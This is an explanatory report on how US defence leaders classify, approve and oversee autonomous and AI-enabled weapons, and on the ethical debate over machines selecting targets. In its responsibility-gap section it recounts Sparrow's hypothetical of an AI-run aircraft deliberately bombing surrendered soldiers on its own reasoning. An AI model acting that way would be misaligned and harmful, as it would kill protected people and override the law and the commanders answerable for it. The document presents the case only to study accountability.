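# How senior military leaders oversee autonomous and AI-enabled weapons, and the ethical dilemmas involved

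## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting tools and the leaders who answer for them

Armed forces now field weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help, and software that recommends targets to the officers who approve attacks. Overseeing these systems means deciding which of them to build, where and when units may use them, and who is accountable when an attack kills the wrong people. Those decisions belong to senior leaders, meaning the generals, admirals and civilian defence officials who approve weapons, set policy or command whole theatres of war. The best-documented rules come from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

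Military leaders have to decide, among other things, what a drone should do when it loses its radio link. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the link shortly before impact. A commander can have the drone break off its attack, which usually means losing it without hitting anything. The commander can also have it continue to a target its operator marked before the link failed, or let it search for a target by itself.

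The operators of many Ukrainian drones find the target by eye and mark it, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. If the link then fails, tracking software holds the drone on course to the target for the last seconds of flight.

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men in Zaporizhzhia, and it seems no human controlled its final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent it towards a particular gas station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks then picked the target, according to The Insider. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. It carried a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, Meduza (2026) reported, so nobody could have called it off. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted with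 no human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Kramer broke the story for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. All the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side.

### Three kinds of system

The Pentagon sorts weapons by who selects the target. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the definitions below come from the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

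An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Such weapons predate the current excitement about AI. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, goes back to the early 1990s. It can circle over an area for up to nine hours, and when it detects emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives this description and points out that a weapon can be autonomous with ordinary software and no machine learning.

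A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that a human operator has selected. The Ukrainian drones with target lock and many "fire and forget" missiles are examples. A group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is harder to apply when targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The Zaporizhzhia strike raises a similar difficulty, since people apparently chose the gas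 station and software chose the tank. Someone could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous, but the argument would be fairly weak if nobody had picked out the tanks beforehand.

A weapon's hardware often doesn't determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. The same drone could fall into either category depending on its settings and orders. In Libya, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, though its maker disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous. To know what kind of weapon a unit has, a leader must therefore ask how the unit will use it as well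 as what the manufacturer built.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, while a person formally decides. The Pentagon's best-known one is Maven, which dates from 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote their decision trees by hand. Developers now train these systems on data, and a single platform may combine satellite pictures, radar tracks and social media posts, then rank possible courses of action for a commander.

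Wood and colleagues argue against debating "military AI" as if it were one thing, because an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. They have a point. If Maven mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a person has at least a chance to notice before anyone fires, but once a Harpy is launched, nobody has a chance to catch a wrong entry in its library. The distinction also matters for oversight, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems and not separate software, even when that software's output determines what the weapons hit.

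### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses other terms, which describe a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target before the weapon attacks. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further human input once activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

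Even when people are "out of the loop," they have plenty to decide beforehand. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people, some of them very senior, believe it requires one. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in the decision to make a lethal attack on a person, and he thought this was well within current policy. Two months earlier, a colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons had said that the army lacked the authority to do without a human in the loop. CSIS says that both statements were wrong and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.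 The 2023 revision did not add it.

The standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon, the setting and the function.

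There are decent reasons for a flexible standard. Dozens of militaries already rely on missile defences that select and engage incoming threats, and requiring a person to approve each shot could make those defences useless against a salvo. Terms such as "in the loop" can also mislead, because an officer who approves every recommendation after a two-second glance is in the loop but exercises hardly any judgment. The drawback of the flexible standard is that nobody can say in advance exactly what would breach it. Many states and campaigners prefer the stricter standard of meaningful human control, though according to Just Security that term is just as ambiguous.

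Officials still cite the human in the loop to reassure people. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The story also reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine treats the human in the loop as current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Leaders can change the practice the official described without breaking any rule.

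### Who decides, and when

The defence secretary, currently Pete Hegseth, is a civilian who heads the Pentagon with a deputy and several under secretaries. The under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition matter most for autonomous weapons. The army, navy and air force departments each have a civilian secretary, and each service has a uniformed chief. These secretaries and chiefs recruit, train and equip the forces but do not command them in war. Theatre commanders, whom the US military calls combatant commanders, do that and answer to the defence secretary and the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises both and assesses what weapons the forces need.

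Specialist officials support these leaders. The general counsel gives guidance on legal questions. The director of operational test and evaluation judges whether tests have shown that a weapon works in realistic conditions. The chief digital and AI officer sets guidance on testing AI, and since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

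Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, according to an internal memo that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command should start work by October 2027. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation from Congress, but according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress, and only its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The mission statement in the memo covers building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems quickly, but doesn't mention reviewing them.

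For the lost-link drone, the process starts when a theatre commander reports a need for drones that keep working under jamming. The chairman then assesses the requirement. At this stage it is easiest to decide whether the drone should only keep tracking a marked target or also search for new ones. Officials then decide whether to develop it. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials. In the next stage, fielding, units receive the drone for real operations, and the service that supplies it must certify that operators have been trained to use it with judgment.

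The theatre commander then issues orders that set the area, hours and targets, but cannot go beyond what officials approved. If they approved the drone only for marked targets, a software change that lets it search for people or vehicles by itself needs new permission from the Pentagon.

The last step in leaders' oversight is investigating strikes. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not attribute the strike to an AI tool. Under the April targeting doctrine, "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools their staff use.

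### The law of war and the five principles

Three principles of the law of war govern all of these decisions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the principles as binding, though it disputes some of the detail.

The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A gas station that serves motorists is a civilian object, but one that fuels army trucks may be a military objective. A program that recognises propane tanks cannot tell the two apart, so somebody has to find out who uses the station before launch.

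The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is based on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, and there is no formula for it.

People who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a drone that is out of contact, because nobody can recall it. The commander therefore has to make these checks before launch and send the drone somewhere the facts are unlikely to change during the flight.

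The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. "Responsible" means that people must use judgment and care and stay answerable for what the AI does. "Equitable" means that the Pentagon must take deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data. "Reliable" means that systems must have well-defined uses and be tested throughout their lives. "Governable", the most concrete of the five for weapons, means that people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

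Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with these principles. For other AI, the principles rest largely on memoranda, including one from 2021 that set out six tenets for carrying them out. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, among them tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, which is how anyone would learn that it needed to be switched off. The ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

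### Why 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". In it, the Department of War (2026) asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend. Each service chief and theatre commander had 30 days to name someone to lead AI integration, and a new board that meets monthly could waive requirements not set by statute. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

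## The moral dispute over letting machines decide whom to attack

The officials updating Directive 3000.09 are joining a debate that philosophers, officers and campaigners have been having for about twenty years. The weapons were hypothetical for most of that time, but in 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut after AI had identified the targets. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), these were probably the first such deaths anywhere. People chose the area to attack, and software then picked out the soldiers within it. A Ukrainian drone maker described the method: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area.

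### The responsibility gap

The most influential argument against this kind of delegation comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, and a human pilot who acted on them would face a war crimes charge. Who should face the charge here? Sparrow goes through the candidates:

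1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths a weapon causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers can't, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will in time do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer can't, because the officer's orders did not determine what the machine chose.
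4. The machine can't, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for what the weapon does, and using it is wrong.

This is called the responsibility gap. No person can fairly be held responsible for the harm, because nobody intended or could foresee what the machine did. Sparrow accepts that this may happen in freak accidents, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He argues that killing people this way treats them like vermin and leaves their relatives without an explanation for their deaths.

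Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Armies already hold that an officer who orders an attack accepts the risk that weapons will go astray, as when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this rule works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails for weapons that really choose their own targets. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

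Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. They think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it, as when someone gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home. By the same reasoning, the people who field a half-competent robot are responsible for what it does. Simpson and Müller expect that these people will usually include senior officers and politicians.

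Simpson and Müller concede a smaller gap in responsibility. They compare the robot to a bridge, which engineers build to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that the task morally requires. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings the bridge down, its builders may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a robot that met its tolerance level might still attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, and there might be nobody to blame for that attack. Simpson and Müller accept this provided that the robot exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

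This reply is convincing for the weapons that exist today. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go awry. Like a Harpy, software that recognises propane tanks doesn't choose its own goals. By Sparrow's test, then, whoever sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia is responsible for the three deaths there.

A worry about fairness survives. A military can always name a responsible officer in advance, but naming someone doesn't give that person control. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many people. If that is right, a captain who used an approved weapon within its limits should carry less of the blame than the officials who set the tolerance level too low. (Whether a court could convict any of them is a separate question.)

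### Dignity

Suppose the weapon never makes a mistake. Many people would still object to it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a campaign group for robot arms control, holds that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case", as Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, puts it. The reasoning behind the dignity argument is roughly this:

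1. To kill a person without violating their dignity, whoever decides must understand that a human life is at stake and judge that there is good enough reason to end it.
2. Software cannot understand that.
3. So a person whom software selects for death suffers a wrong, even if the target is lawful and the aim is perfect.

In a passage about law enforcement, Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity". *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quotes the passage. Police may normally shoot only someone who poses a threat at that moment, whereas soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants who are asleep. Anyone who applies the phrase to war has to explain why it violates human dignity for a machine to make a decision that often involves no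 judgment about the individual when a human soldier makes it.

Sharkey (2018), a critic of these weapons, replies that other weapons and technologies also compromise human dignity, and advises opponents not to rely exclusively on the idea. An artillery shell doesn't understand what killing is, and its crew may know nothing about the people it hits. Asaro's supporters can answer that the crew, or an officer, at least decided to fire at that place, but somebody also decided to launch the swarm near Bakhmut. The underlying disagreement is about how specific the human decision has to be, and whether it must cover this man, this unit or only this field. Neither side explains very well how specific is enough.

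Heller (2023) also objects that critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. This objection is fair against some versions of the argument, but it doesn't quite answer the first premise, since even a confused and frightened soldier knows what it is to die.

The dignity argument has a big practical advantage over complaints about accuracy because better software can't refute it. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the pace of change is a problem for any ban or regulation based on the technology of the time, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The argument also gives a reason to treat weapons that target people differently from those that target radars or missiles. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December blog post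 from the ICRC, urges a ban specifically on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Judgment, mercy and refusal

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

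Ramos thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine decide whom to attack. In ground combat, he argues, soldiers have to infer what people intend from context, and a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Software compares pixels with statistical patterns and produces probabilities. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doesn't expect more data to change this. He concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where the surroundings are less ambiguous.

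This story is an odd argument for human judgment, because human judgment failed in it. Ramos had elite troops and every source of information pointing the same way, and he says that AI flagging contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The story does support the value of having someone responsible for the decision. His weakest claim is that more data won't help. Machines have already done many things that people confidently predicted computation couldn't do, and people can test whether a machine can tell a broom from a rifle in a ruined street.

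A related argument is that soldiers sometimes show mercy by sparing people they could lawfully kill, and that this restraint is worth preserving. A machine built to attack every lawful target will never show it, however accurate the machine is. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed, a veteran of three wars, gives an example from 2022, when he was a volunteer in Ukraine. He wanted to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post in a quiet sector. His platoon commander refused, because killing the Russians would only bring revenge and nobody needed to die. The post was presumably a lawful target, so a drone that fully complied with the law could have attacked it.

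Reed also gives the counterargument: "Restraint is human. So is its collapse." Some members of a unit he later served in reportedly shot bound prisoners. No machine was involved, and he can't promise he would have behaved better. Anyone who cites soldiers' mercy as a reason for human control must also count their revenge killings against it.

The person who refused in Reed's story was a commander, and a commander can also refuse to launch an autonomous drone. But an autonomous drone removes the later chance to refuse, when the person holding the weapon sees the target and decides not to attack. That chance sometimes prevents unlawful orders, as well as needless ones, from being carried out. If nobody is left to make that decision, the officers who authorise the launch become the last people able to refuse.

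### Obeying the law better than soldiers do

The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite lesson from the crimes of soldiers. People in combat break the law partly because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A machine is none of these things, and it doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life. If engineers can program it to respect the law of war, he argues, it should wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do, which would justify using it. Simpson and Müller summarise Arkin's case as resting on the number of lives lost.

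Some officers agree. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force lieutenant general Deptula adds hunger and lack of sleep to the list of things that distort human decisions, and notes that an unmanned aircraft can often circle for longer before anyone has to commit to an attack. Deptula once commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. When Iraq placed air defences next to protected sites, he had his pilots destroy the defences with bombs that contained no explosive. This was an impressive way to spare civilians, but it was a human commander's clever use of precise weapons. He also argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon can select the wrong ones.

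Arkin's critics dispute both the prediction and the principle. Experts disagree about whether robots would put civilians at less risk, which Simpson and Müller call a deep and difficult question. Filler gives a reason for doubt in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a May 2026 chapter published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii. An algorithm trained in cities may learn to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and then keep flagging it in the countryside, where ordinary people do it all day. A fleet of identical drones could repeat that mistake everywhere, whereas a tired soldier makes only one.

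*Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the morality of systematic killing, observes that colonial wars and genocides included highly systematic violence. Removing rage from the battlefield removes one cause of atrocity, but it doesn't prevent atrocities that leaders order. It may even make those easier to carry out, because machines don't feel revulsion at killing. This seems to be the strongest objection to Arkin, and its force depends heavily on who is giving the orders. His argument is serious for a military that intends to follow the law and trains its people to do so, and it could be right in some settings well before it is right in others.

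### Protecting one's own troops

Commanders owe their soldiers protection from unnecessary risk. If a machine can do a dangerous job as well as a soldier, sending the soldier risks a life unnecessarily, so the commander should send the machine.

Almost nobody rejects this outright, and the dispute is about who bears the risk. Some ethicists hold that an army may accept more danger to enemy civilians to protect its own troops. Simpson and Müller disagree, arguing that it is impermissible to use a robot that puts enemy civilians at greater risk than soldiers would have, however many soldiers it saves.

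The argument also supports autonomy less than it first appears to, because a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. Letting the drone pick its own targets adds protection mainly when jamming cuts the link or a person has no time to react. In those cases it can protect troops, such as an infantry unit that needs a drone to reach the gun shelling it. Working alongside such machines may also harm soldiers psychologically. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article in a US Marine Corps University publication, argues that soldiers who become "enmeshed" with them could incur new kinds of moral injury, meaning lasting distress over having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

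### Speed and competition

The argument that currently moves governments most is about losing. It goes like this:

1. In some kinds of combat, the side that finds and attacks targets faster wins.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each attack slows a force down, and the radio link this needs is easy to jam.
3. Rivals will automate whatever others do.
4. Losing to them would be worse, morally as well as militarily, than the harm that automation does.
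5. So a responsible military must automate too.

In 2007, Sparrow expected that requiring human approval would avoid his responsibility problem only in the short to medium term, because once one nation could field weapons without human oversight, every other nation would have a powerful incentive to do the same. This prospect alarmed Sparrow, but Deptula argues for joining the race, warning that the alternative is defeat by nations with "radically different values and interests". The Pentagon sides with Deptula in its January 2026 strategy, which uses the slogan that speed wins.

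Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, answers with a case from naval history in *Navigating the Minefield*. Before the First World War, warships were supposed to stop a merchant ship and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, so in February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, citing military necessity. The sinking of the *Lusitania* that May killed more than 1,100 civilians. Germany held back for a time but resumed in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war and contributed to Germany's defeat. Bell concludes that fear of military disadvantage does not outweigh the need for controls. He would allow a weapon that has lost contact to act by itself only in limited ways and under strict conditions set beforehand.

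Bell acknowledges that the United States championed the restrictions on submarines, then waged an unrestricted submarine campaign against Japan in the Second World War and won. Abandoning a rule can therefore succeed as well as backfire. The episode is better evidence for the third premise than against the conclusion, because it shows how quickly a state abandons limits when it thinks it needs to.

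Others dispute what counts as an advantage. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, from October 2026, concedes that Western militaries can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it because good oversight gives them a strategic advantage. Alliances depend partly on their members' belief that force stays within the law. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* sets out the view that security depends first on respect for legal and moral principles, and only second on the race for new weapons. Simpson and Müller note that many states gave up anti-personnel landmines in the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, so it isn't inevitable that every state will adopt every useful weapon.

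The speed argument is very strong for missile defence, where the targets are only missiles, but much weaker for a planned strike on a building that will still be there in an hour. People who make the argument often start with missile defence and then extend it to planned strikes. Leaders should ask them how many seconds the human check takes and what the force would lose by waiting that long.

### An old trend

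Filler thinks much of this ethical anxiety is "misplaced". Artillery, strategic bombers and precision missiles had already moved the people who kill further from the people they kill. In Filler's view, AI speeds up that trend without changing the moral structure that governs it. A cruise missile has no intentions either, and responsibility has always rested with the humans who authorise force. If nobody answers for an AI's errors, that is because institutions chose that arrangement or were negligent.

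Filler is right about distance, and the point answers the complaint that killing by machine is impersonal. But distance was never Sparrow's or Asaro's main concern. With earlier weapons, War on the Rocks points out, a human had already decided what to hit. A bomber crew at 30,000 feet was far from its victims, but someone had chosen the target. Letting software choose changes who or what makes that decision, which is a separate issue from distance. Filler would answer that a commander who authorises attacks on a category of targets within set limits has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. That is plausible for a narrow category such as radars, but less so as the category widens.

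A trend can be harmful even if it is old. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz agrees that responsibility in war remains human, but wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Filler shares some of this concern. He most fears that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash" and come to experience a killing as something the system authorised instead of something they chose.

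### A safer weapon that nobody can explain

Imagine a commander who has to clear enemy fighters from a town. Staff estimate that an assault by soldiers would kill 20 civilians and an autonomous system would kill 12. The second figure comes from trials in which the system sometimes attacked the wrong people, and its engineers could not work out why.

For Arkin, the machine should clearly go in, because eight more people will live. A commander who thinks mainly of the troops will agree, but might still agree if the estimated death toll with the machine were 25, so the troops' safety should not decide the matter alone. Speed matters little here, since the town can be cleared this week or next.

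Asaro would refuse because twelve people, and every fighter the system killed, would die without a human deciding each case, and saving eight lives doesn't justify that. Sparrow's reasoning also supports refusing if the system chooses its own targets, because the commander would be answering for errors that nobody could have controlled. Ramos would keep the machine out of the streets and use its sensors to warn the soldiers when their information conflicts.

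Simpson and Müller would want to know more about the 12. They borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everybody and leaves 20 deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk fivefold for one million of the people. The second policy saves more lives but is still objectionable, because it sacrifices a minority for the rest. Similarly, if the system in the town tends to mistake farmers carrying tools for men carrying launchers, farmers may be in more danger than they would have been from soldiers, even though the total is lower. Since nobody can explain the errors, the commander can't easily rule this out.

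Filler writes that refusing AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may also leave a commander with dirty hands. But he also writes that no one can ethically use a system that cannot be reliably understood in its operational context, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be preferable. These claims are compatible only if understanding a system doesn't require being able to explain each error, and it probably shouldn't. Regulators can learn how often a malaria drug causes hallucinations without knowing why one particular patient had them, but they need a large trial on people like those who will take it.

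This suggests that the commander can tolerate an unexplained error if the error rate is well established for this kind of town, if no group there faces more danger than it would from soldiers, and if adding human approval would not reduce deaths further. If the trials took place somewhere very different, the figure of 12 is close to a guess, and the apparent saving of eight lives is no reason to send the machine. Asaro would object even if the estimate were perfect.

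### What the public accepts

When no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause in the law of war still protects people under "the dictates of public conscience", so public opinion matters a little. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos ran online in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their design before collecting the data.

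Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images for supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Within each group, the uses ranged from least to most automated.

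In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Support also fell as automation increased, and the drop from human-supervised to fully autonomous use was larger when the system killed people. The fully autonomous lethal system came last in all nine countries. Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

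Moral opposition to autonomous killing barely predicted respondents' views of military AI overall. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but belief in the benefits of AI in general was a stronger predictor even for that system. Hawkish respondents were also more supportive of military AI.

The survey's design limits what leaders can conclude from it. Its autonomous lethal example is a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would draw more principled opposition. Each combination of lethality and automation had only one example, so the ratings may partly reflect opinions of the specific examples, such as evacuation routes or air strikes. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Still, it gives little support to the claim that public conscience plainly forbids autonomous weapons.

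### Which disputes are hardest to settle

The list below ranks the dilemmas from most to least contested. The ranking is a judgment about how much informed people would still disagree even if they accepted all the facts that anyone could realistically establish.

1. Whether software may select human beings for death if it does so accurately. This turns on values almost entirely. No trial result would move Asaro, and none should.
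2. How much human control to give up in order to keep pace with an enemy. The cost of a human check in seconds and lost battles is a matter of fact, though hard to measure in peacetime. How much risk of defeat to accept for a principle is a matter of values, and people who agree about the seconds still disagree about that.
3. Whether to use a weapon that is safer on average but makes errors nobody can explain. Much of this is factual, since it depends on whether the trials resemble the battlefield and on who bears the remaining risk. A disagreement about values is left over, between people who count lives and people who want a reason for each death.
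4. Whether a soldier's chance to refuse is worth keeping, given what soldiers also do in anger. Better records of restraint and abuse would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much an act of mercy counts against a crime.
5. Whether machines will obey the law of war better than soldiers. People argue about this fiercely, but it is a question of fact, and the answer will probably differ between the open sea and a crowded street.
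6. Who should answer for a machine's errors. This is about values, and the positions are closer than they look. Sparrow, Simpson and Müller, Ramos and Filler all want people to answer for what weapons do, and they differ mainly over when it is fair to blame the commander.
7. Whether to send machines in place of one's own troops. Nearly everyone agrees that a commander should, other things being equal. The values dispute is confined to cases where doing so puts more civilians in danger.

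## How senior officials approve an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon has not tried to settle these disputes in its latest published rules, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which don't rule out even autonomous weapons that target people. The directive requires senior review for certain weapons. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before units receive it.

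### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an earlier approval covers it or it belongs to an exempt class. A weapon that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, and so does an old missile that gets new software for choosing its own targets. A new version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The directive doesn't define "substantial", which makes the rule hard to apply to software that developers keep retraining.

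The exempt classes are:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends them to have an autonomous mode.
2. Weapons that defend occupied bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.
3. Weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
4. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that attack equipment, not people, and that an operator supervises and can stop. The Phalanx gun, which has protected US Navy ships since 1980, is the usual example. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the ordinary checks are enough for defences like this.

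That version widened the defensive exemptions. A weapon that defends a base no longer has to be at the base, so its supervisor may monitor it remotely over a network. If an enemy jams the network, the weapon may fire with nobody watching, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). This could save the base from a missile attack, but it could also kill people by mistake, as Patriot air defence launchers did in 2003.

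The exemption for weapons that defend drones was also new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" there. For example, a robot dog that carries supplies could be given an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. If it then wandered near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them, and although tanks count as equipment, they usually have people in them.

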